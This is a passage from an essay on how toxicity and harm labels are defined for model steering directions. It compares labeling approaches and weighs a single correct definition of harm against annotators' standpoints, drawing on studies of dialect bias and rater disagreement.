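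Written definitions can also leave judgments to the grader. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) includes scales for several kinds of harm, from 0 to 5, where 5 is best. Generic swearing that isn't aimed at anyone gets a 4 for harassment, which is a clear improvement on treating all profanity as toxic. On the hate speech scale, "Explicit hateful slur" gets a 2. The scale has no entry for a reclaimed slur, so the grader has to decide whether "hateful" describes the word or the way someone used it.

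The table compares the options.

| Approach | What it needs | What it can correct | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | A better judgment of doubtful texts | Errors linked to a known attribute, such as dialect | Errors nobody suspected |
| Separate labels | Many ratings per text and information about the raters | The loss of minority views in a vote | Which differences are mistakes, and whose labels to use |
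| Annotator policy models | Many labels per person and a list of concepts | Misread instructions and unclear rules | Concepts missing from the list, and the reasons for a rule |
| Probability-weighted vectors | Word lists, questions and suitable texts | Errors specific to an outside labeler | The model's own errors |
| Sparse autoencoders | Many hidden states and a way to name features | Dependence on labels during training | Whether a feature matches the concept, or exists |

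### One definition or several standpoints?

How a developer should choose among these depends partly on whether harm has a correct definition. One view is that it does, or that some definitions are at least clearly better than others, and that careful labeling can get closer to the best one. Another is that a contested concept such as toxicity has no definition apart from the standpoints of the people who judge it. If so, a direction's name should show whose judgment it represents.

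Supporters of a single definition can point to many disagreements that plainly come from mistakes. A worker who thinks "I saw his ass yesterday" is an insult has misunderstood the sentence, and a DICES rater who judges the user instead of the chatbot has misunderstood the task. Sap and colleagues' annotators rated AAE tweets as less offensive once they knew the dialect, which suggests that part of their original judgment came from missing information. A single definition also explains why biased labels are wrong. If labels only reflected annotators' standpoints, we couldn't say that an annotator who rates AAE as toxic and racist posts as harmless is mistaken.

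Some evidence also suggests that disagreement is not mainly a difference between demographic groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared about 75,000 labels from three language models with human annotators' labels. The estimated chance that a model agreed with an annotator varied only between 0.46 and 0.55 across groups defined by gender, race and education. The best predictor of agreement, by far, was how much people disagreed about the particular text. But the study measured whether models side with one group, not how far the groups differ, and it combined all non-white annotators into one category. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), which trained a model on individual annotators' labels, found that white and non-white annotators of hate speech separated noticeably.

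The case for standpoints is that some disagreements remain even when people have the relevant facts. In the IYKYK study, members of the same community agreed only slightly about which posts to report, even though all were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. The study was small, but explaining what a word meant could not resolve these disagreements. Better guidelines don't settle such cases neutrally either. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that tells a model to encourage "a sense of brotherhood", where any clarification would favor someone's understanding of brotherhood. For similar reasons, Aroyo and colleagues describe differences between raters as diversity, rather than assuming they are bias to remove.

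Developers who hold these two views would spend an annotation budget differently. The DICES raters produced 36,400 ratings of 350 conversations. At five ratings per conversation, the same number of ratings would cover 7,280. A developer who believes in one correct definition would probably prefer the larger set, with better instructions, annotators who know the dialect, and experts to settle disputes. A developer who believes in standpoints would want to collect many ratings per text, recruit raters from the groups the system affects, and compute several directions.

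That second developer still has to choose, because a chatbot either writes a sentence or doesn't. Averaging the groups' directions is a kind of vote, and weighting one group more heavily needs a reason. Respecting different standpoints doesn't require using all of them. A company can decline to build its monitor on the judgments of people who consider AAE toxic, but it has to defend that choice on moral grounds and can't present it as noise removal.

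In practice, the two views conflict less than they seem to. Under either one, annotators should see the conversation, be told the dialect and get clear instructions, since a standpoint based on a misreading isn't worth preserving. Disagreement that remains is better evidence of different values than disagreement in ordinary crowd labels. The developer can then compute a direction for each group of annotators and compare them, using two random halves of the same group to estimate how much of the difference is noise. If the groups' directions nearly coincide and flag the same texts, the choice between the two views hardly affects the product. Otherwise, using a single "toxicity direction" hides a choice about whose judgments it reflects.

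Naming the direction after its labels has almost no downside under either view. "Comments that Jigsaw's crowd workers called toxic" is clumsy but accurate. A reader who sees that name next to a high score for an AAE sentence will know to ask whether the workers understood the sentence. If better labels replace the old ones, the name should change too.
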